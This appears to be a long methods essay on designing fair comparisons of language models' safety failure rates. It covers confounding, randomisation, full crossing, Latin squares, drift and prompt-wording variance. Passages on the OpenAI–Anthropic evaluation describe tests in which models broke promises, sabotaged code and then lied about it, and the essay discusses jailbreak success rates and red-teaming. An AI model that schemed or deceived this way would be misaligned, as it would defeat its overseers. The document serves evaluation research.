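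Large networks can also have bottlenecks. If two groups of models share only one prompt style, every comparison between the groups depends on the few cells that involve that style. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, a 2025 paper on the same statistical problem, notes that the usual estimates are imprecise when only a few workers or teachers move between otherwise isolated clusters. Jochmans and Weidner measure bottlenecks with the Cheeger constant. Each way of cutting the network into two parts gives a ratio, the number of lines cut divided by the number of line-ends in the smaller part, and the constant is the lowest of these ratios. In the five-cell design, the cut with the lowest ratio severs one line and leaves five line-ends on each side, so the constant is 0.2. Testing all nine combinations would raise it to 0.56.

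A weakly connected network can also make results look more certain than they are. Jochmans and Weidner examined records of elementary-school teachers in North Carolina, which form a very weakly connected network. Under a simple model of the errors, the conventional standard errors for the teachers' effects were on average about 40% smaller than the actual standard deviations. A ranking of models built from tests that barely overlap could understate its uncertainty in the same way.

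### When effects do not add

The evaluator wanted to compare A with C on style 3 but never tested A on it. A's difference from C on style 3 equals A's difference from B plus B's difference from C, both on that style. The evaluator measured B's difference from C on style 3 but had to use A's difference from B on style 2. The resulting estimate is correct only if A's difference from B is the same on both styles. It is wrong if there is an interaction, meaning that the same change of wording moves the two models' failure rates by different amounts.

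Suppose that A would fail on 34% of style 3 prompts instead of the predicted 19%. Its failure rate on style 3 would then be 12 points higher than C's, not 3 points lower as the chain predicts, yet none of the five measured rates would change. In the running example, A's failure rate is 2 points below B's on plain prompts and 10 points below on pressured ones, so using the plain-prompt gap to estimate the pressured-prompt gap would give an error of 8 points.

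The evaluator cannot detect an interaction from the five measured rates, because the additive model has five unknowns and can fit any five rates in this design. Detecting one requires a sixth cell, such as C on style 1, which closes the route into a loop. The additive model predicts 8% there. A measured rate of 20% would show that effects do not add somewhere in the loop, but it would not identify the model or style responsible. A measured rate of 8% would support the additive model without proving it, since two interactions can cancel out and A would still be untested on style 3.

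Whether effects add also depends on the scale. Statisticians often model rates on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the failure rate divided by the success rate. If effects add on that scale, the same five cells imply that A's rate is 1.7 points below C's on style 1 and 4.8 points below on style 3. The choice of scale changes the size of the gap here but not its direction, and it would matter more if the styles differed more.

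Medical researchers have long used this kind of chain. If one trial compares treatment A with a control and another compares treatment B with the same control, they subtract one result from the other to compare A with B. A review that combines many such links is called a network meta-analysis. Fernández-Castilla and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *Network meta-analysis in psychology and educational sciences*, explain that the subtraction is valid only if the trials are alike in whatever changes the treatments' effects, including their participants and settings. It fails, for example, if the two control groups received different care. An evaluator who links two studies through a shared reference model faces the same risk, because one study may have run that model with a system prompt and the other without.

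Where direct and indirect comparisons both exist, researchers can check whether they agree. In the psychology and education reviews that Fernández-Castilla and Van den Noortgate studied, about 28% of the networks showed disagreement, compared with 12% and 20% in two earlier surveys of medical reviews. These checks also miss problems, and the *Risk of Bias in Network Meta-Analysis (RoB NMA) tool*, a guide for judging such reviews, warns that loop-based checks generally have low statistical power. For networks with no closed loops, it tells reviewers to judge whether the studies are similar enough based on their characteristics.

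### Chains of benchmarks

Researchers already compare language models through chains of shared tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ converts the difference between them into a score between 0% and 100%, and a_b controls how steeply the score rises. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still have comparable values of C if other models link their benchmarks.

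Even in a connected network, the scale is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also fixed its slope, because stretching the whole scale wouldn't change the predictions either. These choices don't affect the order of the models, whereas a confounded design leaves that order undetermined.

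The researchers removed models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to increase the overlap, and they name sufficient overlap as the main practical requirement. Their fitting method penalizes large values, so it can produce a number for every model even when the network is disconnected. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to check separately that the network is connected.

The method also assumes that one number describes a model's capability, so it doesn't allow for specialised models. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing predicted with actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. Because of these interactions between model and benchmark, a chain that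 linked a Claude model to a Gemini model mainly through programming tests would favour the Claude model. The links are also less reliable because many scores came from outside sources that generally ran different models with different surrounding software, so two models' scores on the same benchmark may not come from quite the same test.

Scores from different safety benchmarks are harder to link than scores from different capability benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five safety benchmarks on the same 13 open models in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, but the average failure rate was 20% on JailbreakBench, 57% on HarmEval and 97% on ForbiddenQuestions. If one vendor published its JailbreakBench result and another its HarmEval result, two identical models could appear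 to differ by 37 percentage points.

A benchmark supplies both prompts and a scoring method, and either can cause such a gap. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two effects by scoring the responses to every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's method. With the other four scoring methods, the failure rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts fell from 97% to between 12% and 45%, so most of the excess came from the scoring. Across the whole experiment, changing the scoring method moved a typical model's failure rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points versus 9.9), though with 13 models the researchers call this comparison suggestive.

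The experiment also tests whether the effects are additive. If they were, a harsher benchmark would raise every model's failure rate equally, and the models would keep the same order under every combination of prompts and scoring, apart from noise. The safest and least safe models roughly kept their places. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose owners had removed their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. These rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scoring method, which failed nearly every response. A chain of safety benchmarks may therefore distinguish a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but it is unreliable for the close comparisons that buyers usually care about.

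The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A chain of comparisons across several benchmarks would therefore be more trustworthy for fraud than for privacy.

### Prompts found by attacking one company's models

Giving every model the same prompts removes confounding by wording, but the comparison can still be biased if the evaluator found those prompts by attacking one of the models. This happened in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's half, which compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models. Newer models have since replaced all six, but comparisons of newer models can have the same problem.

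One test gave the model a system message and then a conversation in which the user tried to get the model to violate it. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke failures, had found the user's messages while working with particular models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to the others. OpenAI warned that the results "do not give a strict apples-to-apples comparison", because the other models may have weaknesses that the test does not cover. Both Claude models slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3. OpenAI considered this unsurprising because the examples targeted its own models, though the result also fitted other evidence that the Claude models were good at following system messages.

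Each model received the same wording, so the result is a valid fixed-wording gap for those conversations. But the conversations over-represent the weaknesses of one company's model. Suppose red-teamers have 1,000 conversations, of which 100 always make model A fail and 100 always make model B fail, with 40 in both groups. Each model fails on 10% of the full set. If the red-teamers search only on A and keep the 100 conversations that make it fail, A will fail on all of them and B on 40%. Searching only on B would produce the opposite result. Randomly assigning the 100 conversations would not remove this bias, because it arose when they were selected.

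If the search were equally thorough on both models, the pooled set would contain 160 conversations, and each model would fail on 100 of them, or 62.5%. That rate would greatly exaggerate how often either model fails in general, but the comparison between them would be fair.

The bias can extend to models related to the one under attack. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language tests made harder by using a model to filter the questions. When the filtering model and a tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved, and the paper concludes that such a test can be unfairly difficult for it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that some recent benchmarks drop questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, and it calls it circular to score models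 on questions chosen using their own outputs. A new model that was not on the panel has an advantage over the models that were.

Relatedness may have affected the exercise's tests of scheming, which looked for actions such as breaking a promise or sabotaging code and then lying about it. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. But the developers had built nearly all the scenarios to defeat OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, starting with o3-mini. If that made the scenarios harder for o3 and o4-mini than for the Claude models, similar scores would understate how well OpenAI's models did. Nobody measured this effect, and OpenAI cautioned against direct comparisons between laboratories.

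Another test in the exercise compared the models more evenly. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, tried about 20 variations of each, and scored every model on the 10% of attempts that drew the most harmful responses. The hardest variations could differ from model to model, but the search was equally wide for each, so the result is close to a worst-prompt gap. OpenAI chose the questions from areas that its own policies prohibit, which may favour models trained on those policies. The Claude models appeared to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI attributed most of that difference to its automatic judge, which made more errors on the Claude models.

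OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message, and Claude models have no equivalent of the developer message. OpenAI therefore left developer messages out of its tests of whether a model would reveal a secret from its instructions, explaining that it and Anthropic structure these messages differently. It also used only system messages in the main comparison for a test where the model acts as a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer. Adding a developer message to that test raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75.

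In most confounded designs, the evaluator could test the missing combinations of model and prompt. Here, Claude cannot be tested with a developer message, so the comparison lacks overlap, which requires every model to have some chance of receiving every prompt style being compared. Dropping developer messages put the models under a common condition and gave the controlled direct effect of the model under a system message. A company building a real tutor would use whatever instructions each model supports, so it needs the total effect. For GPT-4.1, the system-message score underestimates how well the finished product would perform.

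### System prompts for some models and none for others

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asked for help with the same contentious topic from opposing political sides, and an automatic judge rated whether the model had engaged equally well with both. All the models received the same pairs, but their standing instructions varied between models, which partly confounded the comparison.

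| Model | System prompt | Thinking setting | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Lowest | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | On | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | Off | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | Off | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | Low | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | Not stated | 66% |

Anthropic had recently added instructions to the Claude.ai system prompt about the behaviour under test, such as giving balanced information and using neutral terms. GPT-5 received no such instructions, so the 6-point gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 combines the effects of the model and the prompt.

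Anthropic disclosed all of this. It said it had included system prompts where they were publicly available, that it could not hold every factor constant, and that system prompts can "appreciably influence" even-handedness. Its summary still ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 above GPT-5 and Llama 4 on the test. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported the scores less precisely, giving both Claude models 95% and placing them "well above" Llama 4 and GPT-5.

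Six models and four prompt conditions (none, Claude's, Grok's and Llama's) make nine unknowns, and six scores are too few to separate all the model effects from the prompt effects. Linking each model to its prompt condition gives a network with four separate pieces: the two Claude models, GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 alone, and Llama 4 alone. Only models in the same piece can be compared without confounding by the system prompt. Gemini and GPT-5 both ran without one and at low thinking settings, so the prompt cannot explain the 8-point gap between them. This gap is the best-supported difference between companies in the table.

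Llama 4 scored 66%, far below the rest. A system prompt may well be an unlikely explanation for so large a gap, but the test doesn't show how much Llama's prompt helped or hurt. Anthropic did examine another difference in the settings by running its own models with extended thinking on, and it found no significant improvement. This makes extended thinking a less likely source of bias for Claude but reveals little about the other companies' models.

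Three extra runs could connect the network, for instance runs of Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Llama 4 without system prompts. A fourth run, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be worth the small additional cost because all six models would then share one condition, and an evaluator could compare them directly without assuming that effects add. An outside group could do these runs, since Anthropic released its prompts and judging instructions and encouraged others to try different configurations.

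Such a test would not replace a comparison of products as people use them, which would require running GPT-5 and Gemini with the system prompts from their own apps. Anthropic's table includes some models run with their vendors' system prompts and others run with none, so it supports neither comparison for all six models.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Sometimes the failure rates measure different things, and rearranging the prompts cannot fix the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a comparison of attack methods in which one method's 89% failure rate was based on the best of 392 responses per request and the other's 31% on a single response. Both methods targeted the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat, so the gap could not reflect a difference between models.

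Let p(x) be the chance that a single response to request x is harmful. The 31% estimates the average of p(x) over requests, under the rival's prompts. The 89% effectively estimates the average of

1 − (1 − p(x))^392

which is the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, if the chance is the same each time. (In the study, a scoring model picked one of the 392 responses for the judge, which gave slightly lower rates than letting the judge see them all.) These are different estimands. Using the same wording for both methods would not make the numbers comparable, and neither would random assignment. An evaluator who crossed every method with every wording, but still counted 392 responses for one and a single response for the other, would get the same kind of gap. In a confounded design, by contrast, the evaluator may have a perfectly good estimand and lack the cells to estimate it.

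The rate for a single response could not be calculated from the published total, because requests differ greatly in how often they draw a harmful response. If every request had the same chance, a rate of 89% over 392 attempts would imply a chance of only 0.56% per response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, about 20% of single responses were harmful under most settings. Some requests succeeded often and others almost never.

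The same problem can arise between two models. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to any request, while model B always responds harmfully to 1% of requests and never to the rest. With one response per request, both have a failure rate of 1%. With 392 responses per request, where any harmful response counts as a failure, A's failure rate is 98% and B's is still 1%. The single-response rate describes what happens when users ask once, and the best-of-392 rate describes what happens when someone keeps trying. It is misleading to compare one model's single-response rate with the other's best-of-392 rate.

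The remedy is to score both methods in the same way. For the two published methods, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the other method 392 attempts too, using the many candidate prompts it had already generated for each request. They also found that studies often define success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Unless the researchers kept detailed records of individual responses, nobody can recalculate the rates.

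## Random assignment and full crossing

Linking models through shared prompts works only if the effects of model and prompt are additive. Random assignment and full crossing don't need that assumption to estimate the average gap between two models, because neither uses one model's results to fill in missing results for another.

### How to draw the assignment

The evaluator first fixes the items and the definition of a failure, then writes the whole pool of wordings before seeing any results. If the evaluator adds wordings after the first results, the pool tends to collect ones on which a particular model does badly. The evaluator then assigns the wordings to the models at random. An ordinary random number generator is good enough, as long as the evaluator cannot redraw until the split looks favourable.

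The evaluator interleaves the models' tests instead of finishing one model before starting the next. The analysis counts every response under its randomly assigned model and wording, including responses that time out or look odd. Dropping these responses can undo the balance created by random assignment, since one model may time out more often on a certain kind of prompt.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, followed these steps unusually strictly. The experiment tested whether two OpenAI models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when it is laid out as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the full plan with a timestamp on 4 August 2026, then took the random draw from a later output of NIST's public random-number service, with no second draw allowed. Each of the 16 blocks had two slots, and one random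 bit per block decided which slot got which format. The experiment made 320 calls to the models, but Panossian gives the effective sample size as 16 because all 20 calls in a block depended on the same bit. The results did not support the hypothesis, and because the plan was sealed, Panossian could not redefine success afterwards.

### Right on average, but not in every draw

Suppose the evaluator of models A and B has a pool of eight wordings. Wordings 1 to 4 are plain, wordings 5 to 8 are pressured, and the averages for each style match the running example.

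| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 22% | 28% | 32% | 38% | 18% |

The evaluator, who does not know these rates, gives four wordings to A and the other four to B at random. Let Z(w) be 1 if wording w goes to A and 0 if it goes to B. The measured gap, ignoring noise in the responses, is

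(1/4) × Σ [Z(w) × r(A, w) − (1 − Z(w)) × r(B, w)]

Each wording has a one-half chance of going to A, so the expected value of Z(w) is 1/2. Substituting that gives

(1/8) × Σ [r(A, w) − r(B, w)]

which is the average gap over the pool, −6 percentage points. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) credits this argument to Neyman. The failure rates are fixed and only the assignment is random, so the proof doesn't require effects to add or the wordings to resemble each other.

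The guarantee applies to the average over all possible draws, but the evaluator makes only one. There are 70 ways to split eight wordings four and four. The measured gap is +14 points if A gets the four pressured wordings, the same misleading result as in the lopsided test, and −26 if it gets the four plain ones. A looks less safe than B in 16 of the 70 draws.

Such imbalances also happen in real experiments. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* re-examines a trial that randomly assigned 185 people to a job-training programme and 260 to a control group. In the programme group, 71% had no degree, compared with 84% of the controls. Random assignment would produce a difference this large only about twice in 1,000 draws.

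Blocking guards against imbalances that an evaluator can foresee. The evaluator sorts the wordings into groups of similar wordings, called blocks, and randomises within each. Here the blocks would be the two styles, and each model would get two plain and two pressured wordings. This rules out the worst draws and leaves 36, with measured gaps from −12.5 to +0.5 points and an average that is still −6.

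### A randomisation test

The same draw allows a significance test without assumptions about how failure rates are distributed. Suppose A gets wordings 1, 3, 6 and 8, and B gets the rest. A's measured rates are 1%, 5%, 18% and 26%, averaging 12.5%. B's are 5%, 9%, 22% and 32%, averaging 17%. The gap, A minus B, is −4.5 points.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two models respond in the same way to every wording. If so, the eight measured rates would have been the same whichever model received each wording. The evaluator can therefore reassign the model labels among the eight rates in all 70 possible ways and calculate the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these relabellings that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Here 44 of the 70 do, so the p-value is 0.63. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence of a difference, even though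 the models truly differ by 6 points.

The most extreme result is that one model has the four lowest rates and the other the four highest. Of the 70 possible assignments, only that one and its reverse produce so large a gap, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Sampling a million responses per wording would make the eight rates more precise, but there would still be only 70 assignments. Fisher's 1935 book uses the same arithmetic in its example of a woman who had to pick out the four cups of tea, from eight, in which the milk was poured first. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking all four correctly.

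An unlucky random assignment can still produce a small p-value. If A gets all the pressured wordings, the p-value is 0.03, but the measured gap has the wrong sign.

The list of relabellings has to contain exactly the assignments that the actual draw could have produced. With blocking by style, only 36 assignments were possible, and the p-value in the example falls from 0.63 to 0.33. But the smallest possible p-value rises to 2/36, or 0.056, so this blocked experiment could never reach the usual 5% threshold. Panossian's 16 blocks allowed 65,536 assignments, so the p-value there could fall well below 5%.

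### Giving every wording to every model

A fresh session can receive any prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to split the eight wordings between the models. In a fully crossed design, both models receive all eight, and the evaluator observes the gap on each one. The gap is −2 points on each of the four plain wordings and −8, −10, −10 and −12 on the other four. The average is −6 points, and it doesn't depend on a random assignment of wordings to models.

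The next table compares the designs when the evaluator collects 1,000 responses from each model. The errors are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated as if responses were independent.

| Design | Wordings per model | Error from the draw | Error from sampling responses | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Random split within styles | 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
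| Fully crossed | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three designs use 2,000 responses and give unbiased estimates of the average gap over the pool. The crossed design spreads the responses over 16 cells instead of eight, which takes almost no extra effort when adding a cell only means sending another prompt to a server. It is far more precise because a hard wording raises both models' averages, so its effect cancels in the comparison. None of these errors includes the uncertainty about wordings outside the pool, which depends mostly on the number of wordings.

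Crossed data allow a different test, which flips the signs of the wordings' gaps in every possible combination. All eight gaps favour A, and only two of the 256 patterns of signs give an average as far from zero, so the p-value is 0.008. The justification is weaker than for the random split because nothing was assigned at random. The evaluator has to assume that, if the models were equally safe, a gap of any given size would be equally likely to favour either one.

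Full crossing can be cheap even with current models. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) crossed six models from three companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with 50 test cases, four conditions and two orders of presentation. The 2,400 calls cost an estimated $34.98. At that price, cost isn't a plausible reason to give each model its own prompts.

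### When chance still has to decide

Crossing requires prompts that the evaluator can send unchanged to every model. A human red-teamer adapts each message to the model's last reply, so the prompts differ from model to model. Having the same person attack model A and then model B does not solve this, because what they learned on A affects how they attack B. The evaluator can assign people to models at random, or randomise the order in which each person attacks them.

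Research on political persuasion has used such designs on a large scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. They randomly assigned each participant who talked to a chatbot to one of four models, and to a prompt that either simply asked the model to persuade or told it to use information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models with 76,977 participants and randomly chose one of eight persuasion strategies for each conversation.

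In both studies, participants' messages depended partly on the model's replies. The messages are therefore mediators, and randomly assigning people to models estimates the model's total effect, including the way people respond to it. A red-teaming comparison with this design would measure how often each model fails when people of similar skill attack it, which is often what a developer wants to know.

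Randomly assigning people and prompts does not separate the effects of a model's size from those of its training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.83-point gain in persuasion among models they gave the same later training. Among models with their developers' own later training, the estimate was 0.32 points and not clearly different from zero. The researchers warn that size and training may be confounded in that second group.

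Live traffic has a similar limit, because a user normally asks a question once and continues from one answer. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes sending each user's prompt to both models, showing the user one of the two responses at random and asking for a rating. A safety evaluator could get full crossing on the first turn by judging both responses for failures. From the second turn on, the conversation depends on which response the user saw, so only the random choice keeps the comparison fair.

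Full crossing can exceed the budget when there are many cells or each run is expensive, as with agents that work for hours. Twenty models, 200 wordings and 500 items make 2 million cells. An evaluator who can afford only 1,000 responses per model should draw 1,000 of the 100,000 combinations of item and wording at random and give the same 1,000 to every model. A separate draw for each model would also be unbiased, but differences between the draws would add noise.

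### Latin squares

When even a small crossed design is too expensive, a Latin square can balance three factors at once. Suppose three red-teamers are to attack three models using three prompt styles. Full crossing takes 27 sessions, and people would carry lessons from one session to the next. A Latin square takes nine:

| | Plain | Pressured | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
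| Tester 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| Tester 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

Each model appears once in every row and once in every column, so it is tested by every tester and in every style. If the effects of tester, style and model are additive, a skilled tester or a harsh style raises all three models' averages equally, so comparing the averages is fair. There are 12 squares of this size, and the evaluator should pick one at random and separately randomize the order of sessions.

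The square can mislead when testers differ in which style suits them. Suppose the three models are equally safe and fail in 10% of attempts in every session, except that Tester 2 is especially good with stories and gets failures in 40% of attempts with them. Only model A is tested with Tester 2's stories, so its average is 20%, against 10% for B and C, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that A is less safe. With a different square, B or C would have looked less safe instead. Choosing the square at random makes the result right on average, as with the eight wordings, but the evaluator has only one square, and its result can still be wrong.

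This is hard to detect from the data. The additive formula uses seven numbers (a baseline and two effects each for tester, style and model) to fit nine failure rates, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for checking the fit. In the example, the formula misses the measured rates by at most 7 points, which noise could hide in a small study. If the interaction affects exactly the three cells that one model occupies, the formula fits perfectly and the evaluator sees no sign of a problem.

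Latin squares are safer for balancing order in an otherwise crossed design. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers from ten models over several weeks, and a Latin square spread fatigue evenly over models and questions. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked every model about all 15 cases, each time offering a list of ten kinds of therapy. It ordered the list with a Williams square, a Latin square in which each option also directly follows every other equally often. All 16 models received the same set of orders.

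### Time and order

Full crossing gives every model the same prompts, but the models can still run at different times. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) tested whether two models keep to a coding rule after an unrelated request, and ran all ten trials on Claude Sonnet 5 before all ten on ChatGPT 5.5. Sato points out that this confounds the model with its place in the sequence. Neither model broke the rule in any trial that could be judged, but if their results had differed, either the model or the running order could have been the cause.

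A model's scores can vary with the time of testing even if the model does not officially change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, which produced a swing of up to 14% of the scale. They suspect that providers save computation when servers are busy, but did not test this.

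The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. Six of the nearly 90 frequencies analyzed passed the 5% significance threshold, but about four would pass by chance even if there were no cycles. The study also used only one problem and one model. Still, its advice to spread runs evenly over a full week is easy to follow, and interleaving protects a comparison whether or not the cycles are real.

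Collecting data in batches can confound comparisons of prompt wordings as well as comparisons of models. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, measured how often nine models failed to return data in a required format. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the baseline prompt failed on 64.9% of attempts, a sterner instruction on 52.4% and a prompt with examples on 50.0%. The two variants ran on a single day, after the last baseline batch, while the baseline runs took nearly three weeks. The variants also covered 30 questions and the baseline 50, with no matching by question. Verma says that the differences may therefore reflect the questions or the time of collection, and draws no conclusion about which prompt works better.

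Matching by question would have solved only part of this problem. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) paired results by task, but its conditions had run at least a day apart. It notes that pairing cannot remove drift that affects everything run in the same period, and it treats a 1.11-point difference between two of its conditions as the one most exposed to such drift. Shuffling the calls would have spread any drift over all the conditions. The six-model experiment shuffled calls within each model, so when a daily quota delayed 160 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calls, the delay should have affected all four conditions about equally.

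### Changes and differences behind the model's name

Some drift occurs because a provider replaces or alters the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 access points run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 access points. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities.

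The average was 0.86 changes per access point per year. At that rate, a two-week study of ten models would have about a 28% chance of at least one change. If a model changes halfway through, interleaving keeps the comparison between wordings fair, but the model's measured failure rate combines the rates of two versions. Evaluators can request a dated version where one exists and repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end to check whether the model's behavior has shifted.

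The proof that random assignment is unbiased also assumes that a response depends only on the prompt assigned to it, and not on what the evaluator sent before. Separate requests through a programming interface normally meet this condition, but requests within a shared conversation do not. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged a series of items within one conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the third item to 100% by the fourteenth. The later items deserved a "no" anyway, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment how much of the rise came from the conversation. In a balanced order there was no significant drift. In consumer apps, a memory feature can also carry information between chats that look separate. Sato used fresh chats in the companies' web interfaces and could not rule this out.

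Settings that differ by vendor remain confounded with the model however the evaluator assigns the prompts. Verma's software capped responses from Anthropic's models at 4,096 tokens and set no cap for OpenAI's. One response from Claude Sonnet 5 used all 4,096 tokens and came back empty, which counted as a failure. In a safety test, the cap would probably make a model look safer, since a response cut off before the harmful part would pass as safe. The six-model experiment avoided the problem by allowing every model 16,000 tokens, after early tests had shown reasoning models running out of tokens.

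Publishing a test prompt can create a difference between models that neither crossing nor randomising can remove. The training data of a model trained after publication may include the exact text, perhaps with a discussion of the right answer, while an older model's cannot. This exposure may make the newer model's failure rate on that text higher or lower than on a fresh paraphrase. The measured gap between the models is correct for the published prompt but may be wrong for the behaviour the prompt was written to test. Evaluators can check by adding newly written, unpublished wordings of the same items to the pool and comparing the gap on those with the gap on the published text.

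## How many wordings a comparison needs

Full crossing gives a fair comparison on the wordings in the pool. Evaluators usually also want to draw conclusions about other wordings, because users will phrase requests in their own ways. Collecting a thousand responses to one wording gives a precise estimate of how often a model fails on that wording, but the sample still includes only one wording.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

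The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used, which came from a 1964 paper by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people spell nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite. Both are wrong, because people spell nouns and verbs equally well across the whole language. Each experimenter draws a random list of nouns and verbs, tests many participants on it and finds a significant difference in the direction they expected, because the first happened to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs. Testing more participants on the same lists would make both experimenters more confident in their wrong conclusions.

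Ball and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-4, now several generations old. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words, using 500 random lists for each wording of the question. It answered correctly 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2% of the time when they introduced the list before asking the question. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, but it covers only the choice of lists, so an evaluator who had tried one wording would not have known that another could change the score by 28 points.

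Ignoring this source of variation can produce many false findings. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, two common tests sometimes found non-existent differences at least ten times as often as they should have. Psychologists were slow to change their methods. Almost four decades after Clark's paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that analyses seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account.

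Wordings count as fixed when the conclusion covers only the wordings tested. A company that will deploy one exact system prompt can compare two models on that prompt alone. Wordings count as random when they stand in for a larger set, including those another evaluator could have written for the same purpose.

A comparison can include both fixed and randomly sampled features. In the running example, the evaluator chose the plain and pressured styles, so those are fixed, but the four wordings of each style are only examples of it. The fully crossed test of these eight wordings had an error of 1.5 points from sampling responses. If the eight wordings were a random sample from one large population, the spread of their gaps would add an error of 1.6 points, for a combined error of 2.2 points. If the evaluator fixes an equal mix of the two styles and only the wordings within each style are random,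 the added error is 0.4 points.

### What shared wordings cancel

To see how many wordings a comparison needs, we can split the outcome of a single response into parts:

y = μ + α(m) + I(i) + P(w) + D(m, w) + e

Here μ is the overall average and α(m) is the effect of model m. I(i) and P(w) are how much item i and wording w each raise or lower every model's failure rate. D(m, w) is the interaction, the extra effect that wording w has on model m in particular. The last term, e, is run-to-run noise. Let s_p be the standard deviation of P across wordings and s_mp the standard deviation of D.

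Suppose models A and B each receive k wordings, with so many items and responses that the other noise is negligible. If each model gets its own random set of wordings, both P and D differ between the two averages, and the variance of the gap is

2(s_p² + s_mp²)/k

If both models get the same k wordings, P(w) appears in A's result and in B's, so it disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Only the interaction remains, and the variance is

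2 s_mp²/k

With s_p = 10 points, s_mp = 5 points and four wordings per model, the standard error is 7.9 points if the models get separate wordings and 3.5 points if they share the same ones. Reaching 3.5 points with separate wordings would take 20 per model.

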